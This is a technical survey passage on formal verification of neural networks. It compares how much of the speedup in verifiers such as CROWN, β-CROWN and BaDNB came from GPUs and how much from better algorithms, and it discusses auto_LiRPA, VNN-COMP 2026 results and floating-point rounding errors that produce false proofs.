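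nnenum, a complete verifier from Stony Brook University, still ran on CPUs in 2024. It uses star sets, which describe a region as a linear image of a polyhedron. A linear layer changes the image but not the polyhedron's constraints. At an unstable ReLU, nnenum can cut the set in two. For the neuron z = x₁ + x₂ and inputs between −1 and 1, the cut runs along a diagonal of the input square. The ReLU outputs z on one side and 0 on the other, so the star sets for both halves are exact.

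With many unstable neurons, the number of pieces can double at every cut. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), nnenum therefore combines several levels of approximation while remaining complete. It uses zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that are quick to compute, alongside the more precise star sets, and relies on an LP solver. That year its developers also added linear bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN, so bound propagation became useful even in a tool that stayed on CPUs and kept its LP solver.

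### What fast bounds left undecided

Wang, Pei and colleagues tested their bounds without splitting. The table shows how many of 100 images remained undecided on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. ε appears to be measured in brightness steps out of 255.

| ε | Undecided with bounds alone | Undecided with bounds and neuron splits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
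| 25 | 100 | 45 |

Bounds alone were enough for very small pixel changes but useless from ε = 10 upward. Splitting settled 46 more images at ε = 5 and 55 more at ε = 25. The gain was larger at ε = 25 probably because violations become common and easy to find when the pixels can change that much.

In a larger set of 800 properties on this network, Neurify proved 91 and found counterexamples for 476. It left the other 233 undecided after an hour each. By contrast, it settled all 178 of its ACAS Xu cases.

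The gap was wider for CIFAR-10. On the seven-layer network, CROWN certified an average ε of 0.00169, while the smallest change an attack could find was about 13 times larger, and neither method could determine whether the network was robust to changes between those sizes.

A faster formula cannot close this gap for every network. Weng and colleagues proved that, when ε limits the total change across all inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can always certify an ε within a factor of about ln n of the true limit, where n is the number of neurons, unless P = NP. Closing the gap on a particular network takes a search, which may require computing very many bounds. On the Base CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN explored about 208,000 branches on average. The single-core times for Fast-Lin and CROWN are for one robustness estimate each, so we cannot tell from them how long a CPU would need for a search of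 that size.

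## How much did moving to the GPU add?

On the three CIFAR-10 networks that most of these studies share, running the same search on a GPU instead of a CPU made it roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. Published speedups are often far larger, but most of them come from comparing programs that differ in algorithm as well as chip. A few experiments changed only one or two things at a time, which allows a rough estimate of how much the chip and the algorithm each contributed.

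### One analysis on two chips

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a CUDA rewrite of DeepPoly, and compares it with the existing parallel CPU version. The two programs compute equally tight bounds and verify the same number of images. DeepPoly ran on a 14-core Intel Xeon and GPUPoly on an NVIDIA V100, a data-center card. The table gives median times per image.

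| Network | Training | DeepPoly, CPU | GPUPoly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.1 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | ordinary | 15 s | 8.0 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | robust | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | robust | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | robust | 309 s | 4.5 ms | 68,000 |

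For the networks with ordinary training, the text of the paper gives speedups of only 190 to 250, which does not match these medians.

The GPU cannot explain the results in the last three rows. DeepPoly traces every neuron back to the input, while GPUPoly, like Luna, skips those that interval arithmetic already shows to be stable. Robust training leaves few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly skips most of the work, and a CPU program could skip the same neurons. On a single GPU, GPUPoly's median time for an 18-layer network was 397 seconds after training on adversarial examples and 17 milliseconds after training with DiffAI, although the DiffAI test allowed larger pixel changes.

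With ordinary training, early stopping helps less, but the ratio is still around 1,000. Part of this ratio may come from how GPUPoly stores its coefficients. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of the layer before. Going back through a 3 × 3 filter and then a 2 × 2 filter gives a 4 × 4 patch, so in a layer of 6 × 6 positions with two channels, only 32 of the 72 coefficients can be nonzero. DeepPoly stores each of these with its position, a format that suits neither GPUs nor CPU vector instructions. GPUPoly packs the patch's coefficients into a small dense array.

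But the two 6 × 500 networks are fully connected, so they have no such patches, and their ratios are just as high. Even the newer GPU in Lu and Yang's tests had only about 100 times the CPU's peak arithmetic speed. A ratio near 1,000 therefore suggests that the CPU program was inefficient and that careful CPU code would have narrowed the gap.

### One relaxation with two solvers

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) kept the triangle relaxation and replaced the solver. A linear program for a whole network is hard to break up because its constraints link each layer to the next. Lagrangian decomposition removes these links by giving every hidden neuron two copies of its input z. The previous layer computes one copy, and the ReLU uses the other. The method adds the difference between the copies, times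 a multiplier ρ, to the function it minimizes. In the real network the copies are equal and the extra term is zero, so any ρ gives a valid lower bound.

The toy network y = −a₁ − a₂ shows how this works. Its neurons have inputs s and −s, with s between −4 and 4. For each neuron, the method minimizes −a + ρz over the triangle with corners (−4, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 4). The minimum is always at a corner, so it is the smallest of −4ρ, 0 and 4ρ − 4. If both neurons have the same ρ, the terms from the first layer cancel, and the bound is

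y ≥ 2·min(−4ρ, 0, 4ρ − 4).

With ρ = 0 this is the interval bound, −8. With ρ = ¼ it is −6, and with ρ = ½ it reaches −4, the minimum of the linear program. Comparing three corner values needs no solver, and a GPU can do it for all neurons and subdomains at once.

De Palma and colleagues put this method into BaBSR, the LP-based verifier from the earlier comparisons. Gurobi ran on six CPU cores, each working on different subdomains. The new solver ran on a Titan Xp GPU, processing 200 or 300 subdomains at a time with 100 iterations per batch. Both versions used the same splitting rule and computed the same kind of hidden bounds on the GPU.

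| Network | Gurobi, six cores | Lagrangian decomposition, GPU | Ratio of times | Ratio of times per subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,352 s, 25% timeouts | 809 s, 20% timeouts | 1.7 | 40 |
| Wide | 1,237 s, 17% timeouts | 499 s, 10% timeouts | 2.5 | 73 |
| Deep | 783 s, 7% timeouts | 207 s, 3% timeouts | 3.8 | 81 |

The GPU version processed each subdomain 40 to 81 times faster but went through 20 to 30 times as many, partly because 100 iterations do not quite reach the linear program's minimum, and partly because it processes more subdomains within the one-hour limit on properties that neither version can finish. Timeouts also pull the ratio of average times toward 1, since each counts as one hour for both versions. Without timeouts, the averages are 603, 752 and 571 seconds for Gurobi and 111, 154 and 102 seconds for the GPU, a factor of about 5 on every network. The true factor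 is probably a little higher, because the GPU version also finished some harder properties.

Running on a GPU did not make up for weak bounds. When De Palma and colleagues used plain bound propagation with fixed slopes, each subdomain took 60 to 170 times less time than with Gurobi, but the search timed out on 66%, 84% and 53% of the properties, far more than with Gurobi on six cores. The speedup is consistent with the factor of about 100 that Xu and colleagues give on a poster comparing CROWN with an LP verifier.

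Good CPU tools also performed about as well as the first GPU version. ERAN, a toolbox that combines DeepPoly with LP and MIP solvers, averaged 806 seconds on the Base network with 14 CPU cores and timed out on only 5% of the properties. On two larger networks, VeriNet, an improved version of Neurify, ran on an eight-core CPU and roughly matched the GPU version, despite a time limit of five minutes instead of an hour.

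### Better search on the same GPU

De Palma and colleagues then improved the search, keeping the same GPU and solver. Their splitting rule, filtered smart branching, first scores all neurons with a quick estimate and keeps at most two candidates per layer. It then runs backward passes for both halves of every candidate split and chooses the split whose weaker half has the best bound. This made the search 1.5 times as fast on Base, 2.1 times on Wide and 7.3 times on Deep, where the average number of subdomains fell from 15,400 to 1,700.

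Changing how the hidden bounds are computed gave a further speedup of 1.6, 1.1 and 2.8 times on the three networks. The original version recomputed fairly loose bounds after every split, while the new one computes tighter CROWN bounds once at the start. Recomputing the CROWN bounds after every split reduced the number of subdomains on all three networks but took longer overall.

The finished verifier, BaDNB, also adjusts the number of solver iterations during the search. It averaged 309, 166 and 10.5 seconds, making it 4.4, 7.5 and 75 times as fast as Gurobi on six cores. On the Deep network, the new solver and the GPU together made verification about 4 times as fast, and the better search sped it up by a further factor of about 20.

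### Tuned bounds and batches

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues measured the effects of tuning and batching separately. All their versions used BaBSR's splitting rule and ran on a GTX 1080 Ti GPU. The table gives speedups over the original BaBSR on one CPU core. The three Base rows group properties by how long BaBSR took to solve them.

| Test set | Fixed slopes, batches | Tuned slopes, no batches | Tuned slopes, batches | Gain from batching with tuned slopes |
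|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 0.89 | 5.6 | 44 | 7.9 |
| Base, medium | 0.91 | 3.7 | 32 | 8.6 |
| Base, hard | 0.95 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Wide | 0.96 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| Deep | 0.95 | 9.9 | 35 | 3.5 |

The headline speedup of around 30 times matches the results on the Deep network and the easier Base problems. Xu and colleagues claim a speedup of up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time. The closest competitor was an earlier version of Lagrangian decomposition, which also ran on a GPU and used BaBSR's splitting rule. It took 230 seconds on the Deep network, compared with 82 for Xu and colleagues' verifier, and the two performed about equally on the hard Base problems.

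Batches of 200 to 400 subdomains gave a factor of only 2 to 9, far below the theoretical maximum of 200 to 400.

The speedup we attribute to each part depends on the order in which we add them. On the easy Base problems, adding batches first gains nothing, and adding tuning then makes the program 50 times as fast. If we add tuning first, it makes the program 5.6 times as fast, and adding batches then makes it a further 7.9 times as fast. Neither order is more correct, because batching helps only when the bounds are tight enough to discard subdomains.

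Xu and colleagues also ran the whole program without a GPU. On one CPU core, it was still much faster than BaBSR and "very competitive" with GNN-Online, an LP-based verifier that runs a trained network on a GPU to choose its splits. Adding cores sped it up less than proportionally, and eight cores were still far slower than the GPU, especially on the Wide and Deep networks.

GNN-Online's times allow a rough estimate of how much of the speedup came from the GPU. GNN-Online averaged 1,642 seconds on Wide and 1,846 on Deep. If the new algorithm took about as long on a single core, it would be 2.0 times as fast as BaBSR on Wide and 1.5 times as fast on Deep without the GPU. The GPU would then add a further speedup of 4 times on Wide and 23 times on Deep. On the Base problems, the same calculation gives a GPU speedup of between 2 and 17 times.

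### β-CROWN with and without a GPU

β-CROWN achieved the largest speedups over LP-based search. With filtered smart branching, it was 20, 37 and 480 times as fast as BaBSR by average time. Wang and colleagues base their claim of a "three orders of magnitude" speedup on a plot of the number of properties each verifier solved over time. The averages understate the gap because BaBSR often timed out.

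Wang and colleagues repeated these runs on a CPU and found that the GPU made β-CROWN at least twice as fast. They conclude that the algorithm accounts for part of β-CROWN's success, and they expect the GPU to help more on larger networks, since these three are very small. That expectation fits the larger gap that Xu and colleagues saw on Wide and Deep.

The better splitting rule contributed less here than in BaDNB, with factors of 1.9, 1.5 and 1.1. On the Deep network it cut the average number of branches from 205 to 41 but saved less than half a second, probably because 205 branches already fit into a single batch of 1,024.

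BaDNB uses the same splitting rule as β-CROWN and also runs on a GPU. β-CROWN was only 2.6, 2.1 and 1.8 times as fast, and it ran on an RTX 3090, a much newer card than BaDNB's Titan Xp. The difference between the two bounding methods may therefore be small.

Wang and colleagues also timed single bounds of equal quality. On seven networks, CROWN with tuned slopes and hidden bounds took 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image. Linear programs with the same hidden bounds took between 40 seconds and 24 minutes, or 15 to 360 times as long. The speedup again reflects both the algorithm and the GPU. The algorithm alone could explain much of it, since Fast-Lin on a single CPU thread was 47 to 133 times as fast as a linear program at the output.

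### Dividing the speedup

The table collects the comparisons. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for Base, Wide and Deep.

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Chip, code, early stopping | Analysis and quality of bounds | 920–1,900 with ordinary training, up to 68,000 with robust training |
| De Palma and colleagues | Solver, six CPU cores to GPU | Relaxation, splitting rule, type of hidden bounds | 1.7, 2.5, 3.8 |
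| De Palma and colleagues | Splitting rule | Solver, GPU | 1.5, 2.1, 7.3 |
| De Palma and colleagues | Hidden bounds | Solver, GPU, splitting rule | 1.6, 1.1, 2.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | LP solver on one core to tuned bounds on a GPU, no batches | Splitting rule | 2.1–5.6, 4.5, 9.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Batching | Tuned bounds, GPU, splitting rule | 2.2–8.6, 2.0, 3.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | CPU to GPU | Algorithm | at least 2 |
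| Wang and colleagues | Splitting rule | β-CROWN, GPU | 1.9, 1.5, 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Everything, compared with BaBSR | Test properties | 20, 37, 480 |

These factors multiply, so we can estimate one by dividing the total by the others. On Wide, the total is 37 and the splitting rule contributed 1.5. If the GPU contributed between 2 and 4, the new bounds, which are tighter and take less computation, account for the remaining factor of 6 to 12. On Deep, the total is 480, the splitting rule contributed 1.1 and the GPU between 2 and 23, which leaves 20 to 220 for the bounds. On Base, a factor of only about 10 remains after dividing out the splitting rule, and the GPU alone could account for that.

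So the better bounds probably contributed more than the GPU did on Wide, and at least about as much on Deep. The ranges are broad because they combine results from *Fast and Complete* on an older GPU with results from β-CROWN on a newer one, and because timeouts distort every average.

Better measurements would narrow the ranges but would not fully separate the GPU's contribution from the algorithm's. Filtered smart branching tests several candidates before each split, which is practical only because a backward pass takes so little time. Computing the hidden bounds only once leads to more subdomains, but it is worthwhile when the GPU can process them in batches. Someone designing a verifier for CPUs might have made both choices differently, so running a GPU design on a CPU probably underestimates what a CPU could do.

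### What counts as a fair comparison

The measured speedup depends heavily on how many CPU cores the baseline uses. Xu and colleagues gave every method one core and wrote that BaBSR could not use more effectively because of Gurobi. De Palma and colleagues got around this by solving different subdomains on different cores. With six cores, and a GPU for the hidden bounds and splitting decisions, their version of BaBSR averaged 783 seconds on Deep, compared with 2,751 seconds in Wang and colleagues' table. Against this faster version, β-CROWN's speedup would fall from a factor of 480 to about 140.

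GPUs and CPUs can also be compared by price. If Gurobi scaled perfectly, it would have matched the average times of Lagrangian decomposition on the GPU with about 10 cores on Base, 15 on Wide and 23 on Deep. Whether the GPU was better value depends on the price of that many cores. The annual competition lets entrants choose between machines of equal price, whereas *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) ran all tools on one machine with 64 CPU cores and an RTX 4090. Using one machine removes hardware differences, but CPU-only tools leave the expensive GPU idle.

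The GPU's advantage also depends on numerical precision. Gurobi calculates with 64-bit numbers (double precision), while PyTorch uses 32-bit numbers (single precision) by default. In double precision, a CPU's vector units typically run at half their single-precision speed, as does the V100, but the GTX 1080 Ti and Titan Xp run at 1/32 and the RTX 3090 at 1/64. On these consumer cards, a verifier limited by arithmetic speed would lose most of its advantage over a CPU if it had to use double precision, though one that spends most of its time moving data or starting GPU operations would lose much less.

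## Did PyTorch-style software matter apart from the chip?

PyTorch runs on CPUs as well as GPUs, so a verifier can benefit from it without a GPU. It mostly helped by reducing programming effort. With the auto_LiRPA library, researchers could compute bounds for a new kind of network, and the gradients of those bounds, without writing code specific to that network. The evidence that PyTorch itself mattered, rather than tensor libraries in general, is much weaker.

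### One rule per operation

Before auto_LiRPA, different groups wrote separate versions of bound propagation for residual image networks, graph networks, recurrent networks and Transformers (the architecture behind most language models), and each group's code worked only for its own architecture. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis* compares this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program the gradients of every new network themselves.

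auto_LiRPA has the same structure as automatic differentiation. It treats a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition or ReLU, and has one bounding rule for each type of operation. The rule takes the coefficients on the operation's output and returns coefficients on each of its inputs, plus a constant. A general program goes through the graph from the output to the inputs, applies the matching rule at every node and adds up the coefficients where paths meet. Xu and colleagues prove that the final bound is valid for any graph without cycles, as long as each rule is valid by itself.

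Take a tiny residual block,

f(x) = x + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1.

The input reaches the addition by two paths, one direct and one through a negation and a ReLU. Starting with coefficient 1 at the output, the backward pass does the following:

1. The addition passes the coefficient 1 to both of its inputs.
2. The ReLU is unstable and gets the lower line with slope 1, so its coefficient stays 1.
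3. The negation changes this to −1.
4. The input adds up 1 from the direct path and −1 from the other, which gives 0.

The lower bound is therefore 0, the true minimum, whereas interval arithmetic gives −1. None of these rules was specific to residual networks.

Transformers need a few more rules. Their attention layers multiply computed values by each other, and a product of two variables isn't linear. But if x is at least p and y is at least r, then (x − p)(y − r) cannot be negative, so

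xy ≥ r·x + p·y − p·r.

For x and y between 1 and 3, this gives xy ≥ x + y − 1. Someone has to derive such a rule once, and it then works in any network that contains a product.

Shi and colleagues benefited from this when they extended branch-and-bound to Transformers, to recurrent networks called LSTMs and to power-grid problems. They kept the existing bounding method for general graphs and developed only the splitting, which was still a lot of work. In an LSTM, for example, one value can feed both a multiplication and a tanh, so splitting its range affects two relaxations at once. They also had to find good splitting points for each function; they computed these points in advance and stored them in a table. On a 4 × 100 network with sine activations, their method raised the share of verified properties from 4% to 60%.

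The graph can also include operations outside the network. Xu and colleagues added the training loss as a final node, so the backward pass starts from one number instead of one margin per wrong class. They report that this made training about two orders of magnitude more efficient on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Because the network's weights are inputs to the graph, like the pixels, the same code can bound how the output changes when the weights change.

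### What hand-written code has to supply

In auto_LiRPA, a bounding rule is written as ordinary array arithmetic, and PyTorch handles the gradients and the execution on the GPU. A programmer working directly in CUDA can call NVIDIA's tuned routines for matrix products, but has to write any gradient code and decide how to arrange the coefficients in memory and divide them among threads.

GPUPoly stores coefficients in small patches, which works well for convolutions but would not suit an attention layer, where every position can depend on every other. A general library can add specialized storage like this later. For example, auto_LiRPA now has a "patches" mode for convolutions and chooses automatically between it and full matrices.

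The labor saved is hard to measure, but Luna, the C++ program by LeCates and Wu, gives some idea. It has about 20,000 lines of code and supports ten types of operation, even though it leaves the array routines and gradients to Torch, the C++ library underneath PyTorch. A CUDA program with the same features would also need its own array routines and gradient code.

### Torch without Python

LeCates and Wu wrote Luna, a reimplementation of α-CROWN, because calling a Python library from a verifier written in C++ or MATLAB is awkward and slow to start. To add an operation to Luna, a programmer writes an interval rule, a CROWN rule, code to read the operation from the network file and, optionally, code for tunable slopes, while Torch provides the gradients.

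One of Luna's refinements shows how convenient this is. When α-CROWN tunes all slopes together, a step that improves the final bound can loosen the bounds on hidden neurons, which may hurt later steps. Luna therefore keeps the best hidden bound found so far. Suppose the best lower bound on a neuron is −2 and the new slopes give −3. Simply using −2 would cut off the gradient, because −2 no longer depends on the current slopes, and the optimizer could not correct them. Luna instead computes

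−2 − (−3) + (−3) = −2

and tells Torch to treat the first two terms as constants. The result is still −2, but its gradient is that of the new bound. In a tensor library this takes one line. With hand-derived gradients, the programmer would have to change the gradient code as well.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 benchmark sets in the 2025 competition's regular track. Both programs took 20 gradient steps without branching and had a limit of 300 seconds per problem. The CPU tests ran on servers with 40 cores per job, and the GPU tests added an NVIDIA A100. The table gives average seconds per problem for five of the benchmarks.

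| Benchmark | Luna, CPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 0.47 | 5.10 | 2.27 | 8.38 |
| ACAS Xu | 1.41 | 6.19 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 8.37 | 9.53 | 5.25 | 11.93 |
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 18.63 | 45.03 | 14.45 | 21.22 |
| CIFAR-100 (residual networks) | 44.88 | 136.59 | 13.32 | 25.37 |

Luna was faster on average than auto_LiRPA on all 11 benchmarks, with and without a GPU. On the CPU, it finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems, while auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Luna's bounds were tighter on five benchmarks, equal on four and very slightly looser on two.

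Much of the difference on small networks is start-up time. On two networks with almost nothing to compute, Luna took 0.53 seconds, while auto_LiRPA took about 4.8, mostly to load Python and PyTorch. This difference in start-up time accounts for nearly the whole gap on safeNLP. A complete verifier starts once and may then bound thousands of subdomains, so the tenfold ratio on safeNLP is a poor guide to how fast it would search.

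Start-up time cannot explain the 92-second gap on CIFAR-100 on the CPU. Python's overhead may be part of the reason, but Luna also handles hidden bounds and slopes differently, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. auto_LiRPA has shortcuts for common types of property, which probably explain why it was faster on some of the aircraft-maintenance problems.

Computing a single bound on a small network was often slower with a GPU. Luna's average time was higher on the GPU servers for 6 of the 11 benchmarks, and auto_LiRPA's was higher for 9. The servers differed in other ways too, so the GPU may not be the only reason. The GPU helped most on the large image networks. The CIFAR-100 averages understate the benefit, because auto_LiRPA timed out on all the larger networks on the CPU, and the CPU averages exclude those runs.

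So a fast α-CROWN does not need Python. LeCates and Wu kept a tensor library in Luna, so we can't tell from it whether a fast α-CROWN needs one. Luna also still lacks the softmax and product rules that Transformers need.

### The 2026 competition as a survey

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, shows what software verifier developers choose when they can also choose their machine. Ladner and colleagues describe three types of Amazon cloud machine, which they treat as equal in cost:

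- 64 virtual CPU cores and 256 GB of memory, with no GPU;
- 32 virtual cores, 128 GB of memory and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of its own;
- 8 virtual cores, 61 GB of memory and an older V100 GPU with 16 GB.

All ten tools that ran with a GPU chose the second type over the third.

The regular track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. On each benchmark the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum score is 2,400. In the table, "solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

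| Tool | Software | Machine | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | PyTorch, auto_LiRPA | GPU | 3,164 | 2344.0 |
| Vibecheck | tensor library not named | GPU | 3,108 | 2278.6 |
| PyRAT | Python | GPU | 2,679 | 1813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | PyTorch, auto_LiRPA | GPU | 2,637 | 1725.5 |
| NNV | MATLAB | GPU, but mostly uses the CPU | 1,991 | 1149.5 |
| CORA | MATLAB | GPU | 1,776 | 1055.5 |
| Bright | JAX | GPU | 2,048 | 1000.5 |
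| n2v | PyTorch | GPU | 1,677 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | PyTorch, auto_LiRPA | CPU | 1,551 | 665.3 |
| ACT | PyTorch | GPU | 1,558 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | Python | CPU | 1,378 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | Python | CPU | 559 | 450.8 |
| Agate | JAX | GPU | 254 | 0 |

PyTorch is common, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Bright, a new verifier written in JAX, uses established methods of GPU bound propagation. It entered only 11 benchmarks because it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, but it averaged 91 points out of 100 on them. CORA processes batches on a GPU from MATLAB. Agate, also written in JAX, uses only simple interval bounds and scored zero, partly because of a last-minute bug. Its developer says it could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input values. Such operations are harder to support in JAX than in PyTorch because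 JAX normally compiles code for arrays of fixed shape.

NNV came fifth even though nearly all its methods run on the CPU. It finished ahead of three tools that use the GPU much more heavily, but this was partly because it covers more types of network. Its score comes from 19 benchmarks, averaging about 60 points each, and Bright solved slightly more problems in total.

The same group at Vanderbilt University also entered n2v, a successor to NNV written in Python with PyTorch. Its main methods are still star sets and zonotopes, and it solves linear programs with the CPU solver HiGHS. Comparing n2v with NNV is the closest the competition comes to testing a change in tensor software alone. n2v scored lower, finding more counterexamples (1,045 against 963) but far fewer proofs (632 against 1,028). It was in its first year and may be less mature, but at least at first, moving to PyTorch did not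 improve the results.

### A minimal verifier on a CPU

SuperSimple is better evidence for the value of a library. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, wrote it as a simple baseline. It searches for a counterexample by gradient steps, then calls the auto_LiRPA library to compute a CROWN bound and, if necessary, an α-CROWN bound. It never splits a problem, and it ran on the machine without a GPU, but it still solved 1,551 problems, 49% as many as α,β-CROWN.

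Most of these were counterexamples:

| | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple's share | 85% | 27% |

A gradient attack needs only a tensor library. For proofs, the library alone achieved about a quarter of what α,β-CROWN did, and α,β-CROWN's branching, cuts, GPU and MIP solver account for the rest.

A quarter is probably an underestimate for problems in general. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Vision Transformer benchmarks, which make up 600 of the 3,373 problems, and had already removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove. The safeNLP benchmark also strongly affects any total, because it has 1,080 problems, all on very small networks.

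nnenum ran on the same type of machine as SuperSimple and is a complete verifier with years of development behind it. It produced more proofs, 683 against 544, but fewer counterexamples and a lower overall score. Coverage again played a part, since the results list nnenum on 13 benchmarks and SuperSimple on 17. A single developer could cover that many because auto_LiRPA already had the bounding rules.

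### Why the scores cannot settle the question

The best tools differ from the others in many ways. α,β-CROWN has a team of nine, several years of published improvements and settings chosen for the competition, while NeuralSAT runs without tuning. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks, alone or with others, and these may favor the kinds of network it has worked on most. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns, so a single bug can cancel the points gained from a good algorithm.

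The choice of machine was not random either. The three tools on the CPU machine were a minimal baseline, an older verifier and SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling. No large team entered a verifier designed to fully use 64 cores. The GPU tools also had 32 virtual cores, which several use for LP or MIP solvers.

Running α,β-CROWN on the CPU machine, or SuperSimple on the GPU one, would be much more informative. Ladner and colleagues have published their evaluation platform, so other researchers could do this on their own servers.

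### A verifier from an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, and it came within 3% of the winning score. In their competition description, they call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from their instructions. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly with Opus 4.8. Wehbe and Bak also work on nnenum, which came eleventh.

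The claim that existing software decides which methods researchers build depends on missing software taking a lot of work to write. If an AI tool can write most of a competitive verifier in two months, avoiding that work is a much weaker reason to prefer one method over another.

Vibecheck also combines zonotopes, star sets, a MIP solver, bound propagation and α-CROWN-style slope tuning, which earlier teams tended to develop in separate tools. Wehbe and Bak describe its GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new".

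But Vibecheck's main ingredients had already been published, and its splitting runs on a GPU, as in the tools that were already winning. It is therefore not an example of a neglected method catching up once someone had the means to program it. Several of its ingredients also had open-source code that the AI model may have seen in training, so existing software may still influence what people build even when nobody calls the library directly. Wehbe and Bak's experience matters too, because they knew which techniques to ask for and Bak had been developing verifiers for years.

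A tool from 2026 is also weak evidence about the choices researchers made between 2017 and 2021, when they had to write and debug such code themselves. The strongest evidence that software mattered in that period is that each group wrote separate code for each architecture before auto_LiRPA, and that later groups no longer had to write much of it.

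## What did fitting verifiers to GPUs cost?

Verifiers built for GPUs and tensor libraries have drawbacks in numerical soundness, memory and the kind of reasoning their search can use. Rounding errors can make a verifier "prove" something false, although CPU solvers have the same problem. During a search, memory limits the size of the batches more than it limits the size of the weights. The search also favors computing many bounds that each take little compute. This bias is clearest on small, puzzle-like problems, where the leading tools now also use a MIP solver.

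### How rounding produces a false proof

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ it can represent only even numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a small example. In 32-bit arithmetic,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,

because the addition rounds back to 2²⁴. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and also in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction first.

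Now suppose a verifier has to prove that

f(x) = 0.5 − (2²⁴ + x − 2²⁴)

is positive for x between 0 and 1. The property is false, since f(1) = −0.5. But a verifier that evaluates the bracket from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gets a lower bound of 0.5 and reports a proof.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. Still, each 32-bit operation can add a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and computing a bound may take millions of operations. GPUs make the total error harder to predict because they divide long sums among many threads, and the order of addition can change with the chip, the library or the batch size.

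The standard remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, the bracket then lies between 0 and 2, so the lower bound on f is −1.5 and the verifier correctly returns "unknown". ReluVal, Neurify and DeepPoly guarded against rounding errors this way on CPUs. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyTorch offers no control over the direction of rounding, so verifiers built on it cannot easily do the same. GPUs themselves support this kind of rounding, and GPUPoly, which is written directly in CUDA, uses it.

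### Solvers make rounding errors too

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, which gets its final answer by encoding the network as a mixed integer program and solving it with Gurobi in 64-bit arithmetic, rather than by bound propagation. They took images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened them until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust. Within the region around each darkened image, they found the image closest to being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it, looking for a version that the real network, running in PyTorch, would classify differently.

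They tried this with 32 images from each of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and five ways of computing a convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that contradicted the proof.

| How PyTorch computed the convolutions | Contradicted proofs, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 18 |
| CPU, default method | 15 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 8 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 9 |
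| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 32 |

The number of failures depended more on the algorithm than on the chip. The two ordinary GPU methods had fewer failures than the two CPU methods, while the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, had by far the most.

The same images did not produce false proofs from CROWN. It verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove anything so close to the limit. This looseness provides a safety margin, but not a guaranteed one. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks for which CROWN gave false proofs. Such networks matter if someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

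In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published another attack with specially built networks, aimed at numerical errors in the MIP solver. When Szász and colleagues tested several verifiers against it, MIPVerify, RefinePoly and MN-BaB gave false proofs, but DeepPoly, DeepZ and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN did not. In this respect, replacing solvers with bound propagation made verifiers safer.

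### The network that people actually run

Even a correct bound may not apply to the deployed network. Verifiers analyze a function on real numbers, while the deployed network is a floating-point program whose output depends on its precision and order of operations. To show how far the two can differ, Szász and colleagues built test networks that classified 98.11% of MNIST digits correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others. One of them, running in PyTorch on a GPU, switched between these accuracies when the batch size changed from 1 to 10.

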